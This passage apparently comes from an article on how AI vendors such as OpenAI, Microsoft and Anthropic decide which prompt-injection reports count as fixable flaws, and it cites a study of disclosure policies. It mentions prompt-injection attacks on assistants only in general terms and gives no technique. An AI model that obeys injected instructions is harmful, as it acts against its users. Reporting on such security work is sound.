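Other AI companies have also had to decide which injections to treat as flaws they can fix. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* notes that an earlier study of disclosure policies gathered its sample before vendors had clarified how their programs apply to AI. According to HackingPassion, in December 2025 OpenAI patched flaws that outside researchers had found in ChatGPT, then said that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully solved". Microsoft and OpenAI have both fixed particular attacks while accepting that the general problem remains. Russell's test of Claude compared how two products behaved, so it doesn't show that Anthropic would have accepted or paid for the same report about its own assistant.
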